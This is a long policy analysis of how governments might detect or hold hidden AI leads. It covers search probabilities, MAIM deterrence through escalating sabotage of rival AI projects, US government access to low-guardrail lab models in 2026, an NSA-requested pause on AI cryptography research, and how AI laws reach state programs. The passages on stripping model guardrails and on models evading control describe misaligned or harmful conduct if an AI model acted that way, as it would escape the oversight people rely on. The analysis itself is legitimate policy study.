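*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Prior | After an empty search with 20% detection | After an empty search with 70% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 4% | about 1.6% |
| 30% | about 26% | about 11% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the argument is so hard to settle. If a search that would detect only a fifth of real programs finds nothing, that rightly hardly changes anyone's mind. Even a good search leaves much of the disagreement in place. Suppose two analysts put the probability of a hidden program at 5 and 30 percent, and a search that would detect 70 percent of real programs finds nothing. Their estimates fall to 1.6 and 11 percent, which still differ by a factor of seven.

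A second search helps only if it could find what the first missed. If an independent search with a 70 percent chance of detection also found nothing, the probability would fall from 1.6 percent to about 0.5 percent. Looking again at the same satellite pictures would barely lower it.

How much an empty search should lower the analyst's estimate also depends on the kind of lead. Suppose the analyst splits the 5 percent prior equally between a lead that needs huge data centers and a lead that comes from better algorithms on modest hardware. The search has a 70 percent chance of finding the data centers but only a 20 percent chance of finding the algorithms. If it finds nothing, the total probability of a lead falls to 2.8 percent. Almost three-quarters of that, up from half, is now for the algorithmic kind, which another search for data centers is likely to miss.

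So far the example has assumed that a search never raises a false alarm. If it raises one in 10 percent of the worlds without a lead, the alarm goes off in 35 worlds with a lead and 95 without one. An analyst who hears the alarm should therefore put the probability of a lead at 27 percent. That is a good reason to investigate, but a government that attacked because of the alarm would be wrong about the lead nearly three times out of four.

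### Errors in both directions

Governments have made this kind of judgment before, with mixed results. The best-known overestimate was the missile gap, the belief among American officials and politicians that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviets tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass-producing missiles. In 1958, US intelligence projected that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about three years. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the likely sites, US intelligence cut its estimate of operational launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was even lower.

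American spy planes had found no large deployment before then, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so anyone who believed in the missile gap could suppose the missiles were somewhere else. The US Air Force had a reason to suppose so, because it wanted more missiles of its own. The high estimates rested mainly on what Soviet factories could produce, and analysts had no good evidence of what the factories were producing. Someone who infers a secret AI lead from a country's stock of chips could make the same mistake.

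The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov reached the right conclusion with far less information. In early 1942 he looked through foreign physics journals for reactions to a discovery he and a colleague had made about nuclear fission. He found none, and noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that their work had become secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so. The Soviet government also had other evidence, since its spies had already obtained British papers about a bomb.

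Silence was a strong sign in 1942 because academic physicists normally published everything important and had no commercial reason to stop. It would be a weaker sign in AI today, because a researcher who stops publishing has most likely joined a company that keeps its methods secret. Flyorov's method might still work if a whole group of specialists in a subject with no commercial value stopped publishing at about the same time.

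The opposite error came to light in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it had developed with much less money and hardware than American labs were using. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, cites an account in The Cipher Brief in which senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. According to the account, their surprise suggested that US intelligence had done only initial research and had given no warning.

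DeepSeek had been publishing papers and releasing models for more than a year before R1, which caught up with American models without clearly passing them. The failure is more worrying in one respect, because analysts missed progress that the company was describing in public. They had been watching chips and spending, but the gains came largely from better algorithms. On the other hand, the surprise ended the day DeepSeek released its model, which a secret state program would not do.

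British and American aircraft confirmed the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles from the air on paper filters, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Even then, some senior Americans refused to believe that their nuclear monopoly was over until they saw further evidence. The essay argues that no similar means of detection is likely to exist for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A trained model can sit on a server and look the same from outside as a worse one, with no explosion to reveal it.

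### Deterrence that needs a visible rival

Some proposals would have governments use such judgments to do much more than issue warnings. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Dan Hendrycks directs the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

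Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have a strong reason to stop another state from building a superintelligence, because that state may be able to dominate everyone else if it controls the system and would endanger everyone if it loses control. They think rivals already have the means to stop it. In the escalation they describe, a rival begins with espionage, then secretly degrades training runs or makes chips fail more often. If that does not work, it launches open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and after that it may bomb them or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

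The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. A state that threatens nuclear retaliation can wait until the missiles are in the air, but under MAIM a state threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds. To do that, it has to know what the rival is building, roughly how far it has got, and where the equipment is.

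Hendrycks and colleagues are optimistic about detecting hidden AI programs. They expect satellites to find undeclared data centers easily, and they suggest that a state could spy on most AI companies with only an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. They add that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. These arguments apply better to labs than to secret state programs. Outsiders often miss data centers smaller than 100 megawatts, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to use Slack for its most secret project.

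Arnold bases his criticism on the difficulty of observing a rival's progress. He argues that chips and data centers are poor measures of it because a new algorithm can matter as much, and DeepSeek is his main example. Progress may also come too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to respond, and work spread over many labs and sites is harder to follow. Espionage can also raise tensions, because a rival may struggle to tell spies checking on its progress from spies stealing its methods.

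Overestimating or underestimating a rival's program could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages what is really a national cloud computing program. In another, American agencies miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. Each side also knows that the other may strike on weak evidence, which gives both a reason to strike first. A policy that depends on seeing rivals' projects also encourages both sides to hide their own or spread false information about them, since a project that looks harmless is safe from sabotage.

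The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors halting the development of advanced AI, tested the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence to work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects most strongly to the lack of a red line that a rival could monitor. Hendrycks had suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. MIRI replies that this point would be very late to react, and that labs will approach it in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A model can also improve a lot after training, through better tools and instructions, in ways its developers do not foresee.

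MIRI also finds the argument about inspections circular. A state is supposed to get inspections by threatening to attack if its rival crosses a red line, but it needs the inspections to know whether the rival has crossed it. It could threaten unrelated targets instead, which would be closer to blackmail and much more dangerous.

Even a state that could see every AI project might not be able to stop one. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after an attack they can return to an earlier version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that the MIRI essay describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. These games are few and informal, but their results fit the technical argument that sabotage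 delays projects.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a US policy institute, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They point out that a state that stops its project loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well keep going and hope that doesn't happen. They also call the threat "unilateral and coercive" and warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks.

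In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer all these critics, mainly by arguing that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say spy agencies will watch foreign AI projects and prepare to disrupt them in any case. MAIM would add agreed steps of escalation, communication between rivals and, eventually, verification.

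Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. By most projections they know of, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. In response to RAND's point about costs, they argue that sabotage can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. That state must spend money protecting its project and may choose less risky methods, and it reveals its intentions if it builds defenses and rejects inspections.

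This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM would create the danger, but it helps less with the problem of a hidden state lead. If poor visibility affects every AI race, MAIM has to work under it too. Fortifying a project reveals a state's intentions only if others know the project exists. The time a recursion takes is useful only to a government that notices the recursion has begun.

The proposal is therefore most useful in a state lag, where the projects that might need deterring are the labs' own, in large, well-known data centers that foreign spies already watch. Against a secret state program, it depends on the same uncertain signs as any other threat assessment, and acting on a false alarm would have far worse consequences. MIRI suggests moving the red lines back to things that are easier to monitor, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of compute. That would make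 a hidden lead based on hardware harder to achieve, but it would delay some of AI's benefits and require inspections that no state has yet accepted. It would also not reveal a program that had got ahead by using better algorithms on chips it already owned.

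## When a state gets ahead by taking the labs' work into secrecy

A government can have better AI than the public without training its own model. It can use the labs' models before anyone else, run them with fewer restrictions, or persuade the labs to stop working on a subject while it continues. During 2026 the US government did some of each. It did not need a secret data center, so estimates of chips and electricity could not have revealed what it was doing.

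Early access and looser restrictions put a state ahead of the public but not ahead of the labs. If the labs stop working in a field at the state's request, however, the state can also move ahead of them in that field.

### How Washington gained access

In May the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. It also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI can keep examining models after release. The companies agreed to supply versions with few or no guardrails, which are the trained refusals and added filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests.

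The agreements let CAISI, a government office, use models that no customer could buy. This is a modest advantage, because CAISI is a civilian body that measures models. Someone who tests a model for a few weeks learns about it but doesn't gain a lasting tool, as a hacking unit would if it kept a copy.

President Trump's executive order of June 2 called for voluntary reviews of up to 30 days before a model's release and gave the intelligence agencies a larger role. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", as Nolan explains in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Officials may classify the benchmarks used for that decision, so a company might never find out why its model qualified.

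Export controls followed ten days later and led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The controls barred foreigners, including some of Mythos's inventors, from the model, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The administration soon lifted the ban. Both models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

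Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA's red teams, which attack friendly systems to find their weaknesses, also lost access to Mythos that month because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. Anthropic had launched that program in April to give selected security organizations early use of the model, and later expanded it to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

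This is some of the best public evidence that the state lags behind the labs. An agency that had an equally good model, or controlled its own copy of Mythos, would not have depended on a company's program for outside testers. But the account comes from a single official, cited in a post by The Economist, and concerns only the red teams, so other parts of the NSA may have kept a copy.

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible. During the preview, the government had a say in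 who could use one of the strongest models in the country.

### The unpublished framework

On August 4 the White House presented the testing framework that the June order had called for. The companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the framework. In early November it was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

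Outsiders know about the framework only through leaks. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither condition is clearly defined. Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and a mixed group of officials reviews it. The model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees have only limited use of it.

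The limit on employees could give the government more use of a lab's newest model than the lab itself has, reversing the usual order. This could last for up to a month, if the lab's staff can barely use the model while officials test it. That isn't a hidden state lead, because the lab built the model and gets it back. The government's advantage is also small, since the model is almost finished and the lab's researchers are probably already working on its successor.

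Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. These include the models that most worry US officials, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Even if the framework included open-weight models, a voluntary American review would probably not have covered Chinese companies.

Accounts differ on how voluntary the reviews are. Nolan says developers may choose whether to submit a model. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that officials told executives the government would review new models, to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons or break into classified systems or nuclear communications. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because every lab had seen in June that the government could force a model off the market.

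The secrecy drew complaints from people who disagree about how strict the rules should be. ARI, which wants enforceable federal rules, called the framework "the rulebook for ensuring they don't endanger the public" and objected that only the companies could read it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favors light regulation, criticized a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put civilians in charge of oversight, did not want oversight "buried inside the national security apparatus". Lawmakers also attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, as Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026).

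Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The official did not say which companies were taking part in the testing program.

If the NSA got the access it wants, it could use unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a combination no lab has. Anthropic's researchers can use Anthropic's unreleased models, but they normally see only the public versions of OpenAI's and Google's. The NSA could compare all of them, choose the best one for each job and have the models check one another's work. It would still be in a state lag, since every model would come from a lab, but it might do better on a particular task than any single lab could.

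The government can also widen its advantage over the public by blocking a model's release. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If a rejected model stays at the lab, only its makers and the government's reviewers know what it can do.

### Versions that refuse less

The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic over restrictions began before the May agreements. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company let the military use its models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It was then the only company that had supplied AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026). Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that American companies rarely receive.

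The NSA and other parts of the Defense Department used Anthropic's Mythos Preview anyway, according to an Axios report that Reuters could not confirm (Reuters, *US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). If true, this is further evidence of dependence, because a department with a better model of its own would have had little reason to keep using one from a company it had just blacklisted.

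A contract that permits all lawful uses doesn't remove the model's guardrails. The model might still refuse to help choose a target or attack a network, even after military lawyers have approved the task. A military customer therefore has a reason to ask for a separate version that rarely refuses.

For some time, labs have made versions of their models that refuse government users less often. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, and said they refused less when working with classified information. A lab can reduce refusals with a little extra training, which costs far less than building the model.

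A model that refuses fewer requests lets people use more of what it can do, even though it is no more intelligent. This advantage is greatest in the fields where labs restrict their customers most, and it grows each time a lab tightens the restrictions on its public version. Anthropic and OpenAI are now tightening their restrictions on code-breaking.

### The code-breaking pause

Much encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. For example, multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. A mathematical weakness is a quicker way to reverse the calculation.

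A faster attack may still be too slow to matter. Suppose the best known attack on a system takes 2^128 steps. A machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years to finish it. An attack that takes 2^100 steps is more than 200 million times faster and would alarm cryptographers, but the same machine would still need about 40,000 years.

Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than they had expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs had not broken encryption, VandeHei reports, but they believed they plausibly could with enough compute. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and use it to break encryption.

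Anthropic has had its AI-powered cryptography research on hold since October, and Google brought its own almost to a standstill in November. In mid-November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes other outlets' reporting. The New York Times found that the NSA had asked the labs to pause their research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

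The public learned all this in about a week. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) gives the order of the reports. The Information first reported OpenAI's halt, and the New York Times then reported the NSA's request to OpenAI and Anthropic. On December 6, Axios described what the labs had told the agency, and Reuters revealed Google's pause and the rules the NSA was considering.

Official statements added to the confusion. On December 2 the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that day, it found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements could be true if an attack saves an enormous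 amount of work but still takes far too long to use.

Two days before those statements, Anthropic had published papers on a theoretical quantum attack on the newest encryption standards. Many people confused this attack with the secret discoveries. Independent cryptographers judged the published attack impractical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). By the end of the week, a US official had assured Axios that people did not need to hoard food.

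In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government's warning had referred to their findings. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They said they had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were tightening the safeguards on the models they sell and the ones they use themselves, to stop the models from helping anyone find new ways to break common encryption.

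Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause and defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument is odd coming from two companies that had reportedly stopped such research at the government's request, and it suggests that they did not fully agree with the request.

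The published accounts disagree about why OpenAI halted its work and what the labs found, as well as whether every lab complied. OpenAI appears to have acted out of its own caution in The Information's account, but to have complied with the NSA in the New York Times'. The companies wrote of weaknesses they had already found, while VandeHei describes progress toward a possible break. The Financial Times' sources said that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites, banking and email. The accounts of the findings may differ only in wording, since a partial weakness is also progress toward a full break. The disagreement about OpenAI's motive matters more, because a company can end a voluntary halt whenever it likes.

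### Clearances and a first look

The rules the NSA is weighing would make the arrangement more lasting. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit customers' use of AI to search for flaws in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA would also see any significant code-breaking result first. The agency has shared the proposals with the labs, but Reuters (in the story carried by Geo News) could not determine whether they would become formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

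There is a precedent for giving the government a first look at research. In 1981 a group of American academics, meeting at the NSA's request, recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their cryptography papers before publication. A clearance requirement would go much further, because the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

Many of the labs' experts are foreigners, and the companies would have to seek exemptions for them or keep them out of the research. One source told Reuters that the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it.

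Altman defended the government's role on a podcast released on December 6. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of special case", because the government has a strong interest in it. He thought the government was right to decide how the work should proceed and "who sees what when". Altman's company depends on the government's goodwill to release its models, so his approval is weak evidence that the policy is wise. But most countries treat code-breaking as a state matter, and a lab that published a practical attack could do immense harm before anyone had replaced the broken system.

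Soghoian thinks the effort is bound to fail, because foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. History partly supports him. The British code-breaking agency GCHQ secretly discovered the method now called RSA in 1973, and three researchers at MIT rediscovered it in 1977. In the 1990s the US government tried to control the export of strong encryption and had to give up. The latest discoveries also support him, since Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses independently.

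But in the 1990s anyone with a computer could copy encryption software. If finding these weaknesses takes a frontier model and a lot of compute, only a few organizations can do it, and three of them have reportedly stopped. Secrecy might then delay an attack long enough to be useful.

How long the pause needs to last depends on how quickly defenders can switch to encryption without these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, and many other organizations will take longer. If Chinese models really are only 90 days behind, they could reach the level of October's American models in January 2027. Chinese researchers would still have to use compute to look for the same weaknesses, so January is close to the worst case. Even so, a pause of a few months is probably too short to protect everyone, and it keeps American researchers from finding out what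 else is weak. One source told Reuters that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause.

### Who was ahead

The episode would make sense if the NSA learned about the weaknesses from the labs, but also if it already knew of them and wanted to keep others from finding out.

| What happened | If the NSA learned it from the labs | If the NSA already knew |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA asked the labs to pause | It feared that China would steal the work | It wanted to go on using the weaknesses itself |
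| It warned the public in December | It had just found out that current systems were weaker than it thought | It expected the secret to get out |
| It credited American companies | They had made the discovery | The credit hid its own earlier work |
| A British official called the discovery "new" | Neither government had known | The NSA had not told its ally, or the official meant new to the public |

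The British remark is the most informative because it came from outside the American government. On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which has worked closely with the NSA for decades. If the NSA had known of the discovery for years, GCHQ would probably have known too, and Whitehouse would have either misled the journalists or not known himself.

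An analyst can infer much less from the request for a pause. Suppose the analyst starts with a 30 percent probability that the NSA already knew. A request to pause might be 90 percent likely if the NSA knew and 70 percent likely if it did not. Whitehouse's statement might be 40 percent likely if the NSA knew and 80 percent likely if it did not. The two likelihood ratios, about 1.3 and 0.5, together lower the probability to about 22 percent. These inputs are guesses, but both explanations would remain plausible under most reasonable choices.

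A case from the 1970s shows how such an episode can mislead outsiders. While designing a cipher that became a US standard, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The NSA asked them to keep it secret, and they did. Two Israeli academics published the method in 1990, and in 1994 one of the IBM designers said the company had known about it since 1974. By most accounts, the NSA had known about it before IBM did. But an outsider who had heard only about IBM's discovery and the NSA's request would probably have concluded that the agency learned the method from IBM.

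This case is harder to settle because the labs have withheld their discovery dates. With those dates, outsiders could at least check whether the NSA had changed its advice or its own systems before the labs reported anything.

Neither story implies that the NSA has better AI than the labs, since its mathematicians could have found the weaknesses without AI. But the New York Times also reported that the agency had spent recent months using AI to test cryptographic standards and had closely guarded the results. Nobody outside the agency knows whose models it used, but a lab's model is most likely, because the agency relied on Mythos earlier in the year.

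Those tests could give the NSA a lead in code-breaking whichever story is true. If the labs stay paused while the agency continues, it will learn more each month that they don't know. It can continue with borrowed models, on chips like those in the secret $9 billion request. The lead would last until a foreign lab or agency did the same work.

### What stays regulated and what disappears

When a state gets ahead this way, the rules on labs still formally apply, because Anthropic and OpenAI trained the models that found the weaknesses. But the knowledge that makes those rules useful becomes secret. The developers found the kind of dangerous ability that a safety plan is supposed to cover, and they consulted intelligence officials in deciding what to disclose. A lab could comply with every published rule while only a few of its employees and the NSA knew the most dangerous thing its model had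 done. Independent researchers, state regulators in New York and evaluators in other countries could not check the lab's account unless the US government chose to brief them.

The clearance proposal would extend this secrecy to the labs. A safety researcher without US citizenship might be unable to read what the company's own model had discovered, and so could not judge whether the safeguards were strong enough. Cleared officials could do some of that checking, but the NSA would then be judging the danger of results it also had reasons to exploit.

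A long pause could even stop the labs from measuring how dangerous their models' code-breaking abilities are. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before releasing them. The same experiments can serve as a safety test or as code-breaking research, depending on who uses the results. If the NSA's restrictions cover both uses, a lab may have to release its next model without knowing how well it breaks codes, or rely on the NSA to test the model and say whether it is safe to sell.

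## Finding out which AI laws reach government programs

A lab that supplies its model to an intelligence agency still has legal duties as the builder. If the agency trains the model itself, or hires a company to train it in secret, perhaps nobody does. To find out how far an AI law reaches, a reader can ask four questions:

- Who counts as a developer?
- What triggers the duty: sale, release, training or internal use?
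- What does the law exempt?
- Who may inspect?

Even without a national security exemption, an AI law can fail to cover every secret state program if it defines developers as private organizations or if its duties begin with a public release. Many people look only for an exemption, so they may not notice these limits.

Five sets of rules are worth checking this way. The EU AI Act applies to companies and public bodies in the EU, and to foreign ones supplying AI there. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty for governments, written by the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on frontier labs. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*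 (2026). China issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in 2023.

### Who counts as a developer

The EU AI Act calls a developer a "provider". The July 2026 text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines the term to include any "public authority, agency or other body". The Council of Europe's treaty covers public authorities and private companies that act for them. Both therefore cover governments by default, and intelligence agencies are excluded only because of an exemption.

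By contrast, both American state laws define a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists what counts as a person, from individuals to corporations, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is also nongovernmental, so the definition leaves out government agencies such as the NSA.

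The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the word "person" without defining it. The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration's *Fee Collection Procedures Law* (2025), a tax statute, counts the United States and its agencies as persons, as far as the law permits. Lawmakers could have done the same in SB 53, so they probably did not mean to cover federal agencies, but only a court could settle the question. The answer would make little difference in practice, because the Supreme Court has held since *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819 that states cannot control federal operations without permission from Congress.

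Both state laws also have a revenue test. Their heaviest duties, including publishing a safety plan, apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An agency gets its budget from Congress, and that money is not revenue in the usual sense.

The revenue test could also help a contractor. If an independent company started up in 2027 and won a $2 billion contract to train a secret model, it would not count as large until 2028, however powerful its model was, because it had no revenue in 2026.

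China's measures define a provider as any organization or individual that uses generative AI to offer a service. A state body could fit that definition.

### What triggers the duty

Under the EU AI Act, it matters whether a developer has made a model or a system. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) explains that a model is the trained network alone, while a system also includes the other parts people need to use it, such as a user interface. For example, GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

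The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when someone places the model on the EU market, which means first supplying it as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. An agency that trains a model and keeps it never does this. Duties for systems can also begin when someone puts a system into service, which includes a developer's own use. Without an exemption, an agency that builds a system around its secret model and starts using it would therefore fall under the Act.

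Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a lab's internal deployment of AI, which Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls an open question. One argument for coverage is that putting a system into service includes using it oneself. Another is that the Act covers organizations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign ones whose systems produce output used in the EU. An argument against coverage is that the Act excludes AI built and used only for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. If internal deployment does not count, a lab's best unreleased model could fall outside the Act, as a spy agency's does.

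The American state laws apply earlier, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training. A large developer must assess the risks of using its own models internally and normally send the state a summary every three months. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, that is, when it makes the model available to someone else.

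Both states make an exception for a model that a developer hands over mainly for evaluation. So a lab that gives federal testers an unreleased model, as labs do under the US access framework, doesn't have to publish a report. Letting an agency keep the model and use it for intelligence work would look like deployment.

The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such clause, so its reach beyond California is unclear.

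China's 2023 measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The exclusion does not name the army or the intelligence services, but "other bodies" is open-ended and could include them, and their secret models would not be public services anyway.

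The Council of Europe's treaty has the broadest trigger, because it covers AI systems from design to retirement, whether or not they are sold or released. The European Commission (2025) notes in a proposal about the treaty that it excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### What the laws exempt

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act contains three exclusions:

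- The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of organization does the work for them.
- It does not apply to AI systems that anyone supplies or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if the system began as a civilian one.
- It does not apply to systems outside the EU market if people in the EU use their output exclusively for those purposes.

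The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an army lends its targeting software to the police, the Act applies to the police's use of it. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, doubt this would work well and ask what would guarantee that the new users met the Act's requirements.

It is unclear whether the military and security exclusions in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act cover general-purpose models. They mention only "AI systems", while the research exclusions elsewhere in Article 2 mention "AI systems or AI models". A lawyer could argue that the drafters chose this difference deliberately and left military models subject to the Act. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* makes the same distinction in its summary of the Act.

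The opposing argument relies on the exclusion for member states' powers, which is not limited to AI systems. A government could argue that any duty on a model built for its spies interferes with its control of national security. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this wording, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke. The question rarely matters for agencies, because they don't sell their models, but it matters more for companies that do.

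Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, a state does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. It could therefore choose whether to apply the treaty to its intelligence agencies. Even if it does not, it must still respect international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defense.

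*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the treaty's national security exemption a blanket exemption. It cites the treaty's official explanatory report, which extends the exemption to any type of organization, so contractors can benefit too. Constantino and van der Linden found that a December 2023 draft exempted only "essential" national security interests, but the final text dropped that word.

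California's and New York's AI laws have no general exemption for national security, but both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. A lab's safety plan therefore does not have to cover what a federal agency lawfully does with the lab's model. The definition otherwise covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

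Neither law settles what happens if a model escapes human control during a lawful federal operation. The lab could argue that the risk came from the government's activity, and a regulator could reply that it came from the model.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. An agency might therefore use a secrecy clause to exempt a lab from some of its duties. The California Legislature did not explain how direct the conflict must be. New York's law has no equivalent clause, though federal law can override either state's rules.

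### Who may inspect

The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can demand documents about general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Since July 2026 it has also had sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). But its powers come from the AI Act, so it cannot inspect anything that Article 2(3) excludes.

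The Council of Europe's AI treaty requires each government to set up its own oversight body, and the member governments meet to discuss how the treaty is working. It does not provide for international inspectors. Chinese regulators can inspect providers of AI services offered to the public and ask how they trained their models.

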